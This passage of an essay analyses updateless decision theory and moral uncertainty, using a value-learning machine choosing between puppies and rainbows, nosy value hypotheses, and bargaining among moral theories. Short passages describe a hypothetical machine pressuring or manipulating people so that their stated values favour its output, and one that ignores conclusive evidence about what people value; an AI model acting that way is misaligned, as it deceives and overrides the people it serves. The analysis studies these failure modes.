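| Make puppies in rainbow-world and rainbows in puppy-world | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Make rainbows in rainbow-world and puppies in puppy-world | 100 | 90 | 95 |

If the machine had to make the same thing in both worlds, it would make rainbows, and the worry would be justified. But it can also choose the policy in the last row, which has almost twice the expected utility, so it makes whatever people turn out to value.

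After seeing that people value puppies, the machine still judges policies by a prior that gives rainbow-world a probability of one half. It makes puppies because the best policy prescribes puppies for that observation. It behaves exactly like a Bayesian who has become certain of puppy-world. It could also announce that it is in puppy-world, if accurate announcements are part of the best policy, just as the agent with the urn stated Bayesian probabilities without updating. The machine acts on evidence about its builders' values, as they wanted, even if one insists that this isn't really learning.

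### Why the best policy follows the evidence

Demski mentions a quick argument for expecting UDT to act as if it learns its values. UDT is optimal in more situations than updateful theories are, so it should act as if it updates wherever that is best, and value learning might be such a case. He cautions that this isn't strictly a theorem, because a proof would need more assumptions and a definition of "optimal". For value learning, the proof is short if each hypothesis assigns value only to what happens in worlds where that hypothesis is correct.

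Suppose there are several value hypotheses. Hypothesis i has a prior probability p_i, and P(o|i) is the probability of observing o if hypothesis i is correct. Let u_i(a) be the utility of action a according to hypothesis i, in a world where i is correct. A policy π prescribes the action π(o) after observation o, so its expected utility is

Σ_i Σ_o p_i · P(o|i) · u_i(π(o)).

We can add these terms in any order, so we can group them by observation:

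Σ_o [ Σ_i p_i · P(o|i) · u_i(π(o)) ].

The expression in brackets for a given observation contains only the action that the policy prescribes for that observation. The agent can therefore maximise each bracket separately. After observation o, the best policy prescribes the action a that maximises

Σ_i p_i · P(o|i) · u_i(a).

A Bayesian who observes o would update her credence in hypothesis i to p_i · P(o|i) / P(o), where P(o) is the overall probability of the observation. She would then choose the action that maximises

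Σ_i [p_i · P(o|i) / P(o)] · u_i(a).

This is the same sum divided by P(o), which is positive and doesn't depend on the action, so the two agents rank the actions identically. The only exception is an observation with a prior probability of zero. The updateless agent's choice after such an observation doesn't affect its expected utility, and the Bayesian formula would divide by zero.

The reasoning is the same as for the umbrella and the weather forecast, except that the utility function now varies along with the facts. It can also be run in reverse to defend updating. *Accuracy-based argument for Conditionalization* (2013) presents Brown's argument, which starts with the acts that are best by the updated credences. If we multiply the expected utility of each act by the probability of the evidence it responds to, and add up the results, we find that no other plan for responding to the evidence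 does better by the original credences. A person who hasn't yet seen the evidence should therefore want her later self to update.

According to Hanany and Klibanoff, dynamic consistency is the main justification for Bayesian updating. It is also the main argument for UDT. These claims are compatible because, in cases that fit the formula, an agent planning in advance would choose to act as a Bayesian would. Dynamic consistency counts against updating only in cases like counterfactual mugging.

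### Unreliable evidence

Evidence about values is seldom conclusive. Suppose the machine hears only from a witness who is right 80% of the time in either world, like the friend Alice consulted about donating. The table gives the value of each bracket in the formula.

| Witness's answer | Make rainbows | Make puppies |
|---|---|---|
| "Rainbows" | 0.5 × 0.8 × 100 = 40 | 0.5 × 0.2 × 90 = 9 |
| "Puppies" | 0.5 × 0.2 × 100 = 10 | 0.5 × 0.8 × 90 = 36 |

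The best policy follows the witness and has an expected utility of 40 + 36 = 76, compared with 50 for always making rainbows. A Bayesian who heard "puppies" would update to 80% on puppies and compare 0.8 × 90 = 72 with 0.2 × 100 = 20. These two results are the numbers in the bottom row divided by one half, the probability of hearing that answer.

If the witness is right with probability q, following the answer has an expected utility of 95q. This exceeds the 50 expected from always making rainbows only if q is above 10/19, or about 53%. If the witness is right 52% of the time, the machine makes rainbows whatever it hears. A Bayesian would do the same, because the evidence is too weak to outweigh the advantage of rainbows, so this behavior doesn't show that the machine has failed to learn.

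An unfavourable prior can also delay learning. If the witnesses' errors are independent, each answer of "puppies" multiplies the odds of puppy-world by four. When puppy-world starts with a probability of 1%, those odds must rise by a factor of 110 before the machine will make puppies. It therefore still makes rainbows after three such answers in a row, and switches to puppies after a fourth. If the prior gave puppy-world a probability of zero, no amount of evidence would be enough.

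When the evidence is unreliable, the choice also depends on how we compare utilities across theories. If we multiply the utilities on the rainbow hypothesis by ten, then after hearing "puppies" from one witness who is right 80% of the time, the machine compares 100 for rainbows with 36 for puppies, and makes rainbows. If the evidence is conclusive, the rainbow hypothesis contributes nothing to the bracket in puppy-world, whatever its scale, so the machine makes puppies. An agent that can find out for certain which theory is right therefore doesn't need to know how their units compare in order to choose well afterwards. It may still need to know this to decide how much to give up to find out.

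### The value of moral information

The same calculation gives the value of what MacAskill and colleagues call moral information. Without evidence, the machine can get an expected utility of 50. Certainty would raise this to 95, so it is worth 45. One witness who is right 80% of the time is worth 26. These values assume that any utility lost in getting the information counts equally on both hypotheses.

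Free information of this kind can't have negative value, because one available policy is to ignore it. It has positive value unless a single action would be best after every possible observation. It is less valuable when a good compromise action is available. Suppose the machine could also make kittens, which are worth 60 on either hypothesis. Without evidence, it would make kittens and get 60. With the witness, it would still follow the answer and get 76, so the witness would be worth 16 instead of 26.

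A policy can specify how the machine gathers evidence as well as its final action. Suppose asking each witness reduces utility by 2. Asking one and following the answer gives an expected utility of 76 − 2 = 74. A better policy is to ask two witnesses, ask a third only if they disagree, and follow the majority. A majority of three is right 89.6% of the time, which gives 85.12 before subtracting for the witnesses. The machine asks 2.32 witnesses on average, so its expected utility is about 80.5. This policy does better because of the third witness. If the machine instead made rainbows whenever the first two disagreed, the second witness would raise expected utility only from 76 to 76.8, which is less than the 2 subtracted for asking. But disagreement returns the odds to even, and at even odds another witness adds 26 before the subtraction.

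A Bayesian who looked only one witness ahead would miss this plan, but one who thought through the whole inquiry would find it. In *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* (2010), the LessWrong writer AlephNeil explains that an agent with a good memory can solve such problems by ordinary updating, working backwards from the last decision. The method works only if the game ends after a finite number of moves and everything in it except the agent's own moves happens by chance. Under those conditions, an updateless agent has the same reasons as a Bayesian to start or stop investigating what it ought to value.

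### The two envelopes

In another of cousin_it's examples, the agent learns by thinking. Demski had imagined a case where people have two candidates for the prior that best represents their beliefs, and only a superintelligent AI can tell which is correct. If one candidate is bad enough, an AI that gave each a weight of one half might cause a catastrophe, so Demski concluded that the AI should update on which one is correct. To question whether this requires updating, cousin_it described two envelopes. One contains $100, and opening the other costs $10,000. Nobody knows which is which, but a long computation would settle it.

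Suppose people build an updateless agent that wants money, and under its prior the $100 is in whichever envelope the computation picks out. If the agent has time, it runs the computation and opens that envelope, for a guaranteed gain of $100. If it doesn't have time, it leaves both envelopes closed, because opening one at random has an expected value of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10,000 = −$4,950. It doesn't need to revise its prior in either case.

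The example is useful for moral uncertainty because moral principles may be more like mathematical truths than like facts about what people happen to want. The agent doesn't know the result of the computation beforehand, but its policy can depend on that result just as it can depend on an observation. The policy could likewise depend on an argument that settled a moral question.

The agent is also cautious when it has learned only part of the answer. Suppose it has time for a shortcut that picks the right envelope 95% of the time. Following the shortcut has an expected value of $95 − $500 = −$405, so the agent still opens neither envelope. It would open the envelope the shortcut picked only if the shortcut were right more than 100 times in 101.

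### What the result depends on

The proof assumes that the value hypotheses make different predictions about something the agent can observe. If P(o|i) is the same for every hypothesis, the observation cancels out of the comparison, and the machine makes rainbows whatever it sees. An agent can also be wrong about these probabilities. If it thinks a witness is right 80% of the time, but the true figure is 51%, it will follow the witness and average 48.45, when it could have averaged 50 by ignoring the answer. A Bayesian with the same mistaken beliefs would make the same error.

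What people say must also be evidence of which hypothesis is correct, rather than what makes it correct. Suppose the machine could pressure everyone into saying they want rainbows, without changing what they value. If the utility function depends on what people value, this would be a bad policy, because the machine would hear the same answer in both worlds and could get no more than 50, when honest answers might have given it 95. But if its designers had defined the correct hypothesis as whatever people say, the machine could get 100 in both worlds by forcing them to say "rainbows".

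The worlds must also not be linked by a predictor. AlephNeil attributes the trouble to "telepathic robots", mechanical parts of the world that respond to the agent's strategy even if the agent hasn't carried it out. Demski gives an example that works like counterfactual mugging, with values in place of money. A powerful being in puppy-world simulates rainbow-world and creates or destroys puppies depending on what happens there. Suppose the being adds 120 to the utility of puppy-world if the machine would make puppies in both worlds. Always making puppies is then worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 210 = 105, which beats the 95 for following the evidence. The updateless machine therefore makes puppies even when it can see that people value rainbows, while an updateful one makes rainbows.

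The proof works only if each hypothesis assigns value to each world separately, as in the simpler form of the theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. If the puppy hypothesis also assigns value to puppies in rainbow-world, then u_i depends on what the policy prescribes for observations the agent makes only in other worlds, and the sum no longer splits into one part for each observation.

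## When does an updateless agent ignore evidence about its values?

An updateless agent can find out for certain what it ought to value and then act as though it hadn't. This can happen if it thinks the right values might be ones that also cover worlds where people hold different values. For example, someone who thinks torture is wrong may think it would be wrong even in a world where everybody, herself included, approved of it. Not all preferences cover such worlds. A man who leaves his piano to his niece probably doesn't care who would have got it if he had been fonder of his nephew.

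A value hypothesis is *nosy* if it assigns value to what happens in worlds where a different hypothesis is correct. Demski, posting as abramdemski (2018), gave an early description of the "nosy neighbors" problem in the comments on the essay *Complete Class*. He credits Diffractor, another LessWrong writer, with discovering and naming it. Demski imagined an updateless agent that is unsure whether vegetarianism or "carnivorism" is right, where the two make different predictions. If vegetarianism is nosy, it counts the meat that people eat in every world, rather than only in worlds where vegetarianism is right.

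### How one world can contain information about another

Nosy hypotheses may seem impossible, because the combined utility function U scores each world only by the hypothesis that is correct there. Puppies therefore add to the score only in puppy-world, and it is unclear what it would mean for the puppy hypothesis to assign value to puppies in rainbow-world.

Demski's answer in *Geometric UDT* starts from the idea that every proposition is either true or false in a given world. To score puppy-world, the utility function might count the locations where "there is a puppy here" is true. But the propositions that are true or false in puppy-world may also include some about things that didn't happen, such as "if people had valued rainbows, the machine would have made puppies". Demski calls these "windows to other worlds". If the utility function uses them, it is still a function of puppy-world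 alone, but its value depends on the machine's policy for rainbow-world.

This doesn't require other worlds to exist, or even a truth about what would have happened in them, because a good proxy is enough. Somebody in puppy-world might run a detailed simulation of rainbow-world, or carefully think through what would have happened there. Mathematics alone may be enough, because if every mathematical statement is true or false, mathematics contains a specification of both worlds, or a close approximation. In Dai's formulation the machine is a program, so its output on the input it would receive in rainbow-world is a mathematical fact, which also holds in puppy-world. The machine's choice of policy determines this fact, although the machine has no influence over most of mathematics.

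Values that apply to any world may be quite natural. *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions* begins with an agent inside the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The agent wants as many gliders as possible, small patterns that travel across the grid. The post then extends the agent's utility function to every possible universe. It encodes each universe as an infinite sequence of zeros and ones, reads the sequence as a history of the grid by a fixed method, and scores it higher when more cells obey the rules and more of those cells contain gliders. An agent with this function looks for the Game of Life wherever it might occur and tries to maximise gliders there. The post suggests that a good description of human preferences probably has a similar form, with people and their emotions in place of gliders. If so, the function also applies to worlds where people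 value something else, unless somebody adds a clause to exclude them.

A predictor can produce the same effect even when no hypothesis is nosy, as the being did when it rewarded puppy-world if the machine would make puppies in both worlds. A broad prior can also contain stranger links between worlds. Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* describes worlds where lizards reward updateful policies.

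### Puppies and rainbows again

Demski's second version of the puppies-and-rainbows problem has the same set-up and numbers as the first, but under each hypothesis, outcomes in the other world now count as much as outcomes in its own. If people value puppies, puppies are worth 90 in puppy-world and another 90 in rainbow-world.

| Policy | If people value rainbows | If people value puppies | Expected utility |
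|---|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 0 | 90 + 90 = 180 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 100 + 100 = 200 | 0 | 100 |
| Make puppies in rainbow-world and rainbows in puppy-world | 100 | 90 | 95 |
| Make rainbows in rainbow-world and puppies in puppy-world | 100 | 90 | 95 |

The updateless machine makes rainbows in both worlds. In puppy-world it can be certain that people value puppies and can tell them so, but it still fills their universe with rainbows. The worry that cousin_it answered in the first version is therefore justified in the second.

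Evidence about values is worth nothing in the second version, whereas certainty was worth 45 in the first. The best policy is now worth 100 with or without evidence, so the machine would give up nothing to get evidence. Giving people what they value is worth as much as systematically giving them the opposite, because both policies produce rainbows in one world and puppies in the other, and under either hypothesis it doesn't matter which world gets which.

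### How nosy a hypothesis has to be

People may care less about other worlds than about their own. Let the *cross-world weight* λ be the value a hypothesis assigns to an outcome in the other world, divided by the value it assigns to the same outcome in its own world. λ is 0 in the first version of the problem and 1 in the second. Let p be the prior probability that people value rainbows.

In puppy-world, making puppies adds (1 − p) · 90 to the policy's expected utility, through the puppy hypothesis. Making rainbows there adds p · λ · 100, through the rainbow hypothesis, which assigns a reduced value to rainbows in puppy-world. With conclusive evidence that it is in puppy-world, the machine therefore makes puppies only if

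(1 − p) · 90 > p · λ · 100.

| Prior probability of rainbows (p) | The machine makes puppies in puppy-world only if λ is below |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | about 0.009 |

At even odds, the hypothesis has to be almost fully nosy to make the machine ignore evidence about what people value. But if the machine starts out 99% confident that people value rainbows, a cross-world weight of 1% is enough to make it ignore conclusive evidence that they value puppies.

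The same can happen in the other direction, because the machine makes rainbows in rainbow-world only if p · 100 exceeds (1 − p) · λ · 90. If both hypotheses have the same λ, the machine therefore follows conclusive evidence in both worlds only if the prior odds of rainbows, p/(1 − p), lie between 0.9λ and 0.9/λ. For λ = 0.1, p must be between about 8% and 90%. For λ = 0.5, the range narrows to between about 31% and 64%, and at λ = 1 it vanishes. The machine then makes rainbows in both worlds if p is above 9/19, or about 47%, and puppies in both if p is below that.

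Nosiness also limits how much any evidence can influence the machine. Suppose it makes an observation that is L times as likely in puppy-world as in rainbow-world. If λ = 0, the observation multiplies the odds in favour of puppies by L, just as it would for a Bayesian. With nosy hypotheses, what the machine does after this observation matters on the puppy hypothesis in both worlds, with weights of L and λ, and on the rainbow hypothesis too, with weights of 1 and λL. The observation therefore affects the choice as much as ordinary evidence that multiplies the odds by

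(L + λ) / (1 + λL).

This never exceeds 1/λ, however large L is. If four independent witnesses, each right 80% of the time, all answer "puppies", their answers should multiply the odds by 256, but with λ = 0.1 the machine acts as if they had multiplied the odds by about 9.6. More witnesses can't raise that factor above 10, and a machine that starts with a probability of 1% for puppy-world needs a factor of 110, so no number of witnesses is enough.

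A single nosy hypothesis can cause this. The only cross-world weight in the condition for making puppies in puppy-world is that of the rainbow hypothesis, so it doesn't matter whether the puppy hypothesis is nosy. In the 2018 discussion, however, Demski thought it plausible that nosiness is self-limiting in the way probability is, since putting some of your "caring measure" on other worlds leaves less for your own. Suppose the odds are even and only the rainbow hypothesis is nosy. If its value of 100 must be split equally between the worlds, rainbows are worth 50 in each. In puppy-world, the machine compares 0.5 × 90 = 45 for puppies with 0.5 × 50 = 25 for rainbows, and makes puppies.

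This reduces the problem but does not remove it. At p = 0.9, rainbows still win in puppy-world by 45 to 9. If both hypotheses are equally nosy, dividing their values halves every number and leaves the machine's choice unchanged. Requiring every hypothesis to have the same total amount of caring to distribute is also an intertheoretic comparison, and it needs as much justification as any other.

When there are many hypotheses, the wrong ones can together outweigh the correct one, even if none of them could alone. Diffractor explained in the 2018 discussion that an agent judging by the prior then values what happens in our world according to a combination of many utility functions, each weighted by how much it depends on what happens in our world. He concluded that building an updateless value learner with such a prior would be a bad idea because the learner would add "extra junk" to our world.

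For example, suppose there are ten hypotheses with a prior of 10% each. One assigns 90 to puppies and nothing to anything else. The other nine are fully nosy, and each assigns 15 to rainbows and 80 to a different outcome that is worthless on every other hypothesis. In puppy-world, puppies contribute 0.1 × 90 = 9, and each of those nine outcomes contributes 0.1 × 80 = 8. But rainbows contribute 9 × 0.1 × 15 = 13.5, so the machine makes rainbows, which aren't the best outcome on any of the ten hypotheses.

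### When no uncertainty is left to resolve

At λ = 1, the calculation becomes very simple. Whatever world the machine is in, an action a adds

V(a) = p · u_R(a) + (1 − p) · u_P(a)

to the policy's expected utility, where u_R and u_P are the utility functions of the rainbow and puppy hypotheses. V is the same in every world. The machine therefore behaves exactly like one that is certain of its values and whose only utility function is V. At even odds, this function gives rainbows 50 and puppies 45, so the machine makes rainbows everywhere.

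V is also the expected choiceworthiness of each action under the prior credences. Someone unsure between two moral theories might reasonably use this average until she learns more, but the machine uses it permanently, even though it can learn more. Yudkowsky's agent with the sealed coin also acted on an average, but only because it could never find out how the coin had landed.

The choice of units therefore matters much more with fully nosy hypotheses than in the first version of the problem, where conclusive evidence made the comparison between the hypotheses irrelevant. If we increase the puppy hypothesis's unit by 12%, puppies are worth 100.8, and the machine makes puppies in both worlds instead of rainbows. What it does with the whole universe depends on a ratio that many philosophers think has no correct value, and no observation can change the outcome.

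The machine may also choose a compromise it would have abandoned in the first version. If it can also make kittens, which are worth 60 on either hypothesis, it makes them everywhere, even when it knows exactly what people value.

### Are moral theories nosy?

The severity of the problem depends on whether anyone has values like these. cousin_it had trouble making sense of them. He pointed out that for an agent unsure whether it values paperclips or staples, a nosy hypothesis would be "I value paperclips, even in the world where I value staples". This is consistent, despite sounding contradictory, if the first "I" is the actual agent, judging what a version of itself with different values should produce.

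In the 2018 discussion he offered a moral example. Someone thanks Zeus for telling him that cows have feelings, and concludes that eating them would be wrong even if Zeus had told him they had none. cousin_it thought this irrational and not worth modelling. He then replaced Zeus with a computer called HAL, which might have a glitch. Someone who has learned from HAL that cows have feelings can sensibly say that eating them would be wrong even if HAL had mistakenly told him otherwise. This requires only two possible worlds and an adviser that is sometimes wrong, so the person doesn't need nosy preferences.

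Agents with and without nosy preferences can behave the same way. Suppose eating a cow is worth 10 if cows have no feelings and −100 if they do, both possibilities are equally likely at first, and HAL is right 90% of the time. If HAL says that cows have no feelings, eating one has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, so an agent without nosy preferences refuses the steak whatever HAL says. If HAL were right more than 10 times in 11, this agent would eat the steak when told that cows have no feelings. But an agent whose vegetarian preferences are nosy enough would still refuse, even if HAL became more reliable.

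Diffractor accepted and defended the Zeus example. He wrote that if we contemplate a mathematical universe whose inhabitants have decided that torture is good, it isn't obviously irrational to hope that a cosmic ray reverses the values of an agent there. Nosiness seems to fit moral convictions better than tastes, since many people would share that hope, but hardly anyone hopes that people in another universe who like staples will end up with paperclips.

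Some accounts of moral language support this. In *By Which It May Be Judged*, Yudkowsky discusses the suggestion that "fair" is a *rigid designator*, a term that refers to the same thing in every possible world, here something to do with equal division. He doesn't think the word fixes its own reference, since a person who used the same sound for something else wouldn't be saying anything false. But he does want to talk about one particular logical entity. If fairness is such an entity, it doesn't become unequal division in a world where people use the word differently. *Morality as Fixed Computation* contrasts his view of what one should do with the instruction "Do what I want", which gives different advice to people with different wants.

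Moral theories are usually meant to hold in all possible worlds, but whether this makes them all nosy depends on what makes a value hypothesis correct. For a machine trying to find out what people value, the correct hypothesis varies from world to world. On a theory that suffering is bad whatever people think, suffering is still bad in the worlds where people don't mind it. If the theory gives those worlds full weight, it has λ = 1. But a theory on which people should get what they want can support different outcomes in different worlds without being nosy.

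Alice is unsure whether she must donate to strangers, and is trying to find out which moral theory is true. If moral truths are necessary, a false theory isn't correct in any possible world. Utilitarianism can then apply to every possible world without applying to any world where a rival theory is true. That leaves Carr's pairs of a theory and a world, such as "Kant is right, and the world is like this". If utilitarianism is true, this pair is impossible, and the claim that suffering is bad in every possible world doesn't settle how much weight to give suffering in an impossible one.

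Utilitarianism has implications for what Alice does after hearing a bad argument for Kant, but the ordinary calculation already includes that case. It is a possible situation in which utilitarianism is true and the evidence is misleading, like HAL's glitch. The necessity of moral truths therefore doesn't by itself prevent Alice from learning which theory is true. An updateless agent in her position has trouble only if a theory also assigns value to what she would do in situations that could never arise if that theory were true. A utility function that counts suffering anywhere in mathematics might do this.

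### Is making rainbows a mistake?

Demski presents the machine that makes rainbows in puppy-world as a failure. cousin_it objected that the machine is right if we take the assumptions at face value. If neither hypothesis distinguishes between the two universes, finding out which one we are in is pointless, and we should make rainbows because they take fewer resources to make.

This argument applies the defence of paying in counterfactual mugging to values. In puppy-world, the machine gives up something that people there want for the sake of a rainbow-world that doesn't exist, just as the agent in counterfactual mugging gives up $100 for the sake of a nonexistent heads world. In both cases, the policy had the highest expected utility in advance. Anyone who accepts the sacrifice in counterfactual mugging but rejects it in puppy-world needs to explain the difference.

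In his reply to comments on *Geometric UDT*, Demski distinguished two meanings of "50% rainbows and 50% puppies". If it best describes people's actual preferences, he agreed that the machine should maximise rainbows. But it could instead describe people's credences about their true values, which are one or the other. In that case, the best outcome for them is to get whatever they truly value, and a machine that makes rainbows regardless risks an avoidable catastrophe. The rejoinder was that this distinction doesn't matter if the values are nosy. If people who truly value puppies want puppies everywhere, and people who truly value rainbows want rainbows everywhere, then neither group wants the machine to adapt its output to the values it finds.

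Demski described his argument as having "a somewhat frequentist flavor". A frequentist statistician assumes that a population has some true average and looks for methods with guarantees that hold whatever that average is. Demski likewise assumes that people have true values and looks for a policy that they can know is better by those values, even if it doesn't maximise their own estimate of expected utility. He claims that his bargaining remedy has such a guarantee.

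But the table of policies shows that no guarantee of this kind favours following the evidence over always making rainbows. Following the evidence scores 90 against 0 for always making rainbows if people value puppies, but 100 against 200 if they value rainbows. Someone who doesn't know which group she belongs to can't know that following the evidence serves her true values better. She knows only that it avoids the worst result, and she must decide whether this is worth giving up 5 units of expected utility. Demski mentions that *Knightian* uncertainty about values, meaning uncertainty without definite probabilities, could justify such caution, but says that this isn't his argument.

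If kittens are available, following the evidence looks worse still. Kittens in both worlds are worth 60 + 60 = 120 on either hypothesis, while following the evidence is worth 90 on the puppy hypothesis and 100 on the rainbow hypothesis. People can then be certain that their true values, whichever they are, favour ignoring the evidence. Demski seems to have found the objection somewhat persuasive. In an earlier draft of his reply, which he posted below the final one, he wrote that the case for tying a machine's values to ours relies on our values not being nosy, and began looking for another way to justify that assumption.

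Another commenter thought that the example leaves out something important about people, which is that they want to follow a good process that they trust to decide between puppies and rainbows. On this view, they aren't uncertain about some abstract right answer, and a well-built machine would follow the same process. This explains why making rainbows in puppy-world looks so wrong, but only by changing the preferences in the example. A person who wants each world to get what a good process would recommend there doesn't assign the same value to puppies in both worlds. Her values aren't nosy in the relevant way, so an updateless machine that represented them correctly would follow the evidence.

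cousin_it is therefore right about the example as stated. The machine makes no error in calculating what to do, and an updateful machine would do worse by the same prior. The mistake, if there is one, is in describing people as fully nosy when they would actually prefer a machine that does what they turn out to want. With the piano this is obvious. With torture it is much less so, and a designer who is unsure how far people's values extend can't settle the matter by pointing out that the result is unwelcome.

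### Cheap repairs

A designer who wants the machine to follow the evidence could give nosy hypotheses a prior probability of zero. A low probability may not be enough. Suppose a non-nosy puppy hypothesis has a prior of one half. A fully nosy rainbow hypothesis needs a prior of more than 45% to outweigh it in puppy-world, but if its scale is 1,000 times as large, a prior above 0.045% is enough. This is worse than the usual swamping problem, because conclusive evidence against an ordinary theory removes its influence, however high its stakes, but doesn't remove the influence of a nosy one.

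Demski objects to this repair because human values may well be nosy. If they are, the machine has ruled out the truth from the start, and no evidence will change its mind. People with nosy values would also do worse by their own standards. In the kitten example, a machine that ignored their concern for other worlds would follow the evidence and give them 90 or 100, when it could have given them 120.

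It may also be hard to exclude nosy hypotheses without excluding ones that seem reasonable. Suppose someone cares about simulated minds as much as biological ones, and a computer in puppy-world runs a detailed simulation of rainbow-world. She then cares what the simulated machine does to the simulated people, which depends on the real machine's policy for rainbow-world. To give her values a probability of zero, the designer would have to rule out in advance that simulated suffering matters.

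A commenter on *Geometric UDT* proposed the other simple repair, which changes the machine's goal. The commenter thought the designers were wrong to tell the machine to find the pattern in people's values and maximise it "globally". They should have said "locally", so that the machine prefers its output in each world to match the pattern it observes in that world. This sets λ to zero by design, whatever people's values are. The machine then makes rainbows in rainbow-world and puppies in puppy-world, for an expected utility of 95.

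A local machine is closer to what most people would want from a machine meant to serve them, but it has an incentive to change the pattern it observes, like the machine told to value whatever people say. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, describes a conflict between learning future values and following current ones, which gives an agent a motive to manipulate how it acquires its values. In puppy-world, the machine gets 90 utility by making puppies. If it can make people appear to value rainbows by giving up c utility, it gets 100 − c, so it will manipulate them whenever c is below 10. A fully nosy machine has no such motive, because it makes rainbows whatever people seem to value. Armstrong also presents an "indifferent" agent that avoids the problem entirely, so a local machine needn't be manipulative, but its designers would have to add this protection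 separately.

"Locally" is also hard to define. The simulation of rainbow-world runs on a computer inside puppy-world, so the designers must decide whether the simulated people count as local. *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions* describes another restriction that fails. An updateless agent whose utility function gives little weight to the distant future can still care a lot about it, because the distant future of one possible universe is the beginning of another, and the agent's prior includes both.

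The local repair also doesn't address predictors. If a predictor in puppy-world rewards a policy of making puppies in both worlds, a machine with purely local preferences may still make puppies in rainbow-world. Supporters of UDT wouldn't want to change this, because the same reasoning leads the agent to pay in counterfactual mugging. Demski's own remedy keeps the nosy hypotheses in the prior and chooses the policy by bargaining among them.

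## Can rival moral theories bargain over a policy?

Philosophers had their own reasons for treating moral uncertainty as a bargaining problem, mainly that bargainers don't need a common unit of value. A person torn between two theories can imagine a representative for each and ask what the two would agree to. The answer depends on whether they negotiate over a single act, several decisions at once, or a complete policy.

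### Choosing one act at a time

My Favourite Theory, the rule of acting on the theory one finds most credible, deals with each decision separately. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, describes a case in which this goes wrong. Someone has a credence of 50% in each of two theories, T1 and T2. She knows that a new paper contains a strong argument for one of them, but not which, and thinks either equally likely. Say the argument will raise her credence in the theory it supports to 60%. (Gustafsson allows any rise of less than 25 percentage points.) She will then have to go up or down, with these results:

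| The paper supports | Up | Down |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | 5 on T1, 1 on T2 | 4 on both |
| T2 | 1 on T1, 5 on T2 | 4 on both |

Under My Favourite Theory she goes up in either case, because up is always the better option on the theory she then finds more credible. Before she reads the paper, there is a 60% chance that it will support T1 if T1 is true, so on T1 this policy has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4. By symmetry, it is worth 3.4 on T2. Always going down is worth 4 on both theories. So she has followed a policy that is worse on every theory she takes seriously, and we can see this without comparing the units of one theory with those of the other.

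Several other rules that avoid such comparisons have the same fault. They include choosing the option most likely to be right and the Borda rule, a voting rule that scores each option by how many alternatives it beats and loses to on each theory. Lockhart's proposal to equalise the gap between the best and worst available options also has this fault, as does equalising the variance among the options. Gustafsson thinks the problem is general. Without a comparison of units, all we can say about either choice is that two theories disagree and one is slightly more credible, which seems to leave no reason to go down.

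Gustafsson also gives a second version of the case, which doesn't rely on the odd way the stakes change with the news. Instead, a separate chance event decides which theory has more to lose. With credences of 60% and 40%, My Favourite Theory then leads to a policy worth 5.3 on both theories, whereas always playing safe would be worth 6.

Maximising expected choiceworthiness avoids the trap. If we take the numbers in the table at face value, up is worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 and down is worth 4, so the person chooses down. Gustafsson points out that even an arbitrary exchange rate between the theories is enough to avoid the trap, provided the person never changes it.

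She could also choose a plan beforehand and stick to it, which decision theorists call *resolute choice*. Gustafsson rejects this. He thinks that it would require her to ignore moral evidence, and that it gives one moment in her life an authority over the others that nobody has explained. An updateless agent does give its starting point that authority, but its policy can still respond to the evidence. It has four policies to choose from:

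| Policy | Value on T1 | Value on T2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always go up | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Go up only if the paper supports T1 | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| Go up only if the paper supports T2 | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| Always go down | 4 | 4 |

Always going down is a sensible compromise here because the evidence is weak. If the paper were going to raise her credence to 90%, always going up would be worth 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6 on both theories, and representatives of both would rather follow the evidence than always go down. Each column counts only what happens if that theory is true, so neither theory is nosy.

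### A parliament of theories

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested in 2006 that a morally uncertain person should imagine a parliament, and he developed the idea with Toby Ord. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it. The delegates bargain for one another's support and then vote, and the person does what the parliament decides. Without bargaining, a theory with 51% of the delegates could win every vote. Bargaining lets a minority of delegates offer support on issues they care little about in return for help on the ones they care about most.

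In 2010 Wei Dai compared the parliament with averaging, using an example where the two lead to opposite choices. An egoist thinks there is a 1% chance that a single power will come to control the universe, an outcome he values as much as a 1 in 5 billion chance of controlling it himself. Otherwise he will own a five-billionth of the solar system. Project A would raise the chance of a single power taking control from 1% to 1.001%. Project B would make him a million times richer if none does. He is 99% confident that his utility grows with the logarithm of the resources he controls, and 1% confident that it grows with their square root.

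Project B is better if the logarithm is right, but project A has the higher average expected utility because the square root grows so much faster. Dai put the resources of the universe at 10^120 units and those of the solar system at 10^77. On the square-root hypothesis, project A then adds about 2 × 10^45 to expected utility and project B about 4 × 10^36. On the logarithmic hypothesis, the projects differ by less than 20. Project A would therefore have the higher average even if the credence in the square root were 10^−44. In the parliament, 99 delegates want project B and one wants project A, so it seems clear that B wins.

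Someone who dislikes swamping will prefer the parliament's answer, but someone who thinks stakes should count may wonder why a theory with so much at stake has no influence. Dai didn't choose between these views, and the parliament as described is too vague to settle how much a single delegate could get by bargaining.

### The bargaining model

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, make the idea precise by dropping the votes and keeping the negotiation. The parties are the theories in which the agent has some credence. Each theory must assign numerical values to options and rank gambles by expected value. The parties can agree on any available option or on a lottery between options, and if they fail to agree, they get a *disagreement point*, which has a value d_i on theory i. The solution is the option a that maximises

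Π (u_i(a) − d_i)^p_i

where u_i(a) is the value of the option on theory i, p_i is the agent's credence in that theory, and no theory may do worse than at the disagreement point. This is the Nash bargaining solution, named after the mathematician John Nash, with credences as bargaining weights.

If we multiply one theory's values by ten, this product rises by the same factor for every option, so the solution doesn't change and the agent needs no exchange rate between theories. Splitting a theory into identical versions doesn't change the solution either. If she splits a theory with a credence of 0.6 into two versions with credences of 0.3 each, their two factors multiply to give the original factor, with its exponent of 0.6. The model therefore avoids the trouble that My Favourite Theory had with the two versions of the family theory.

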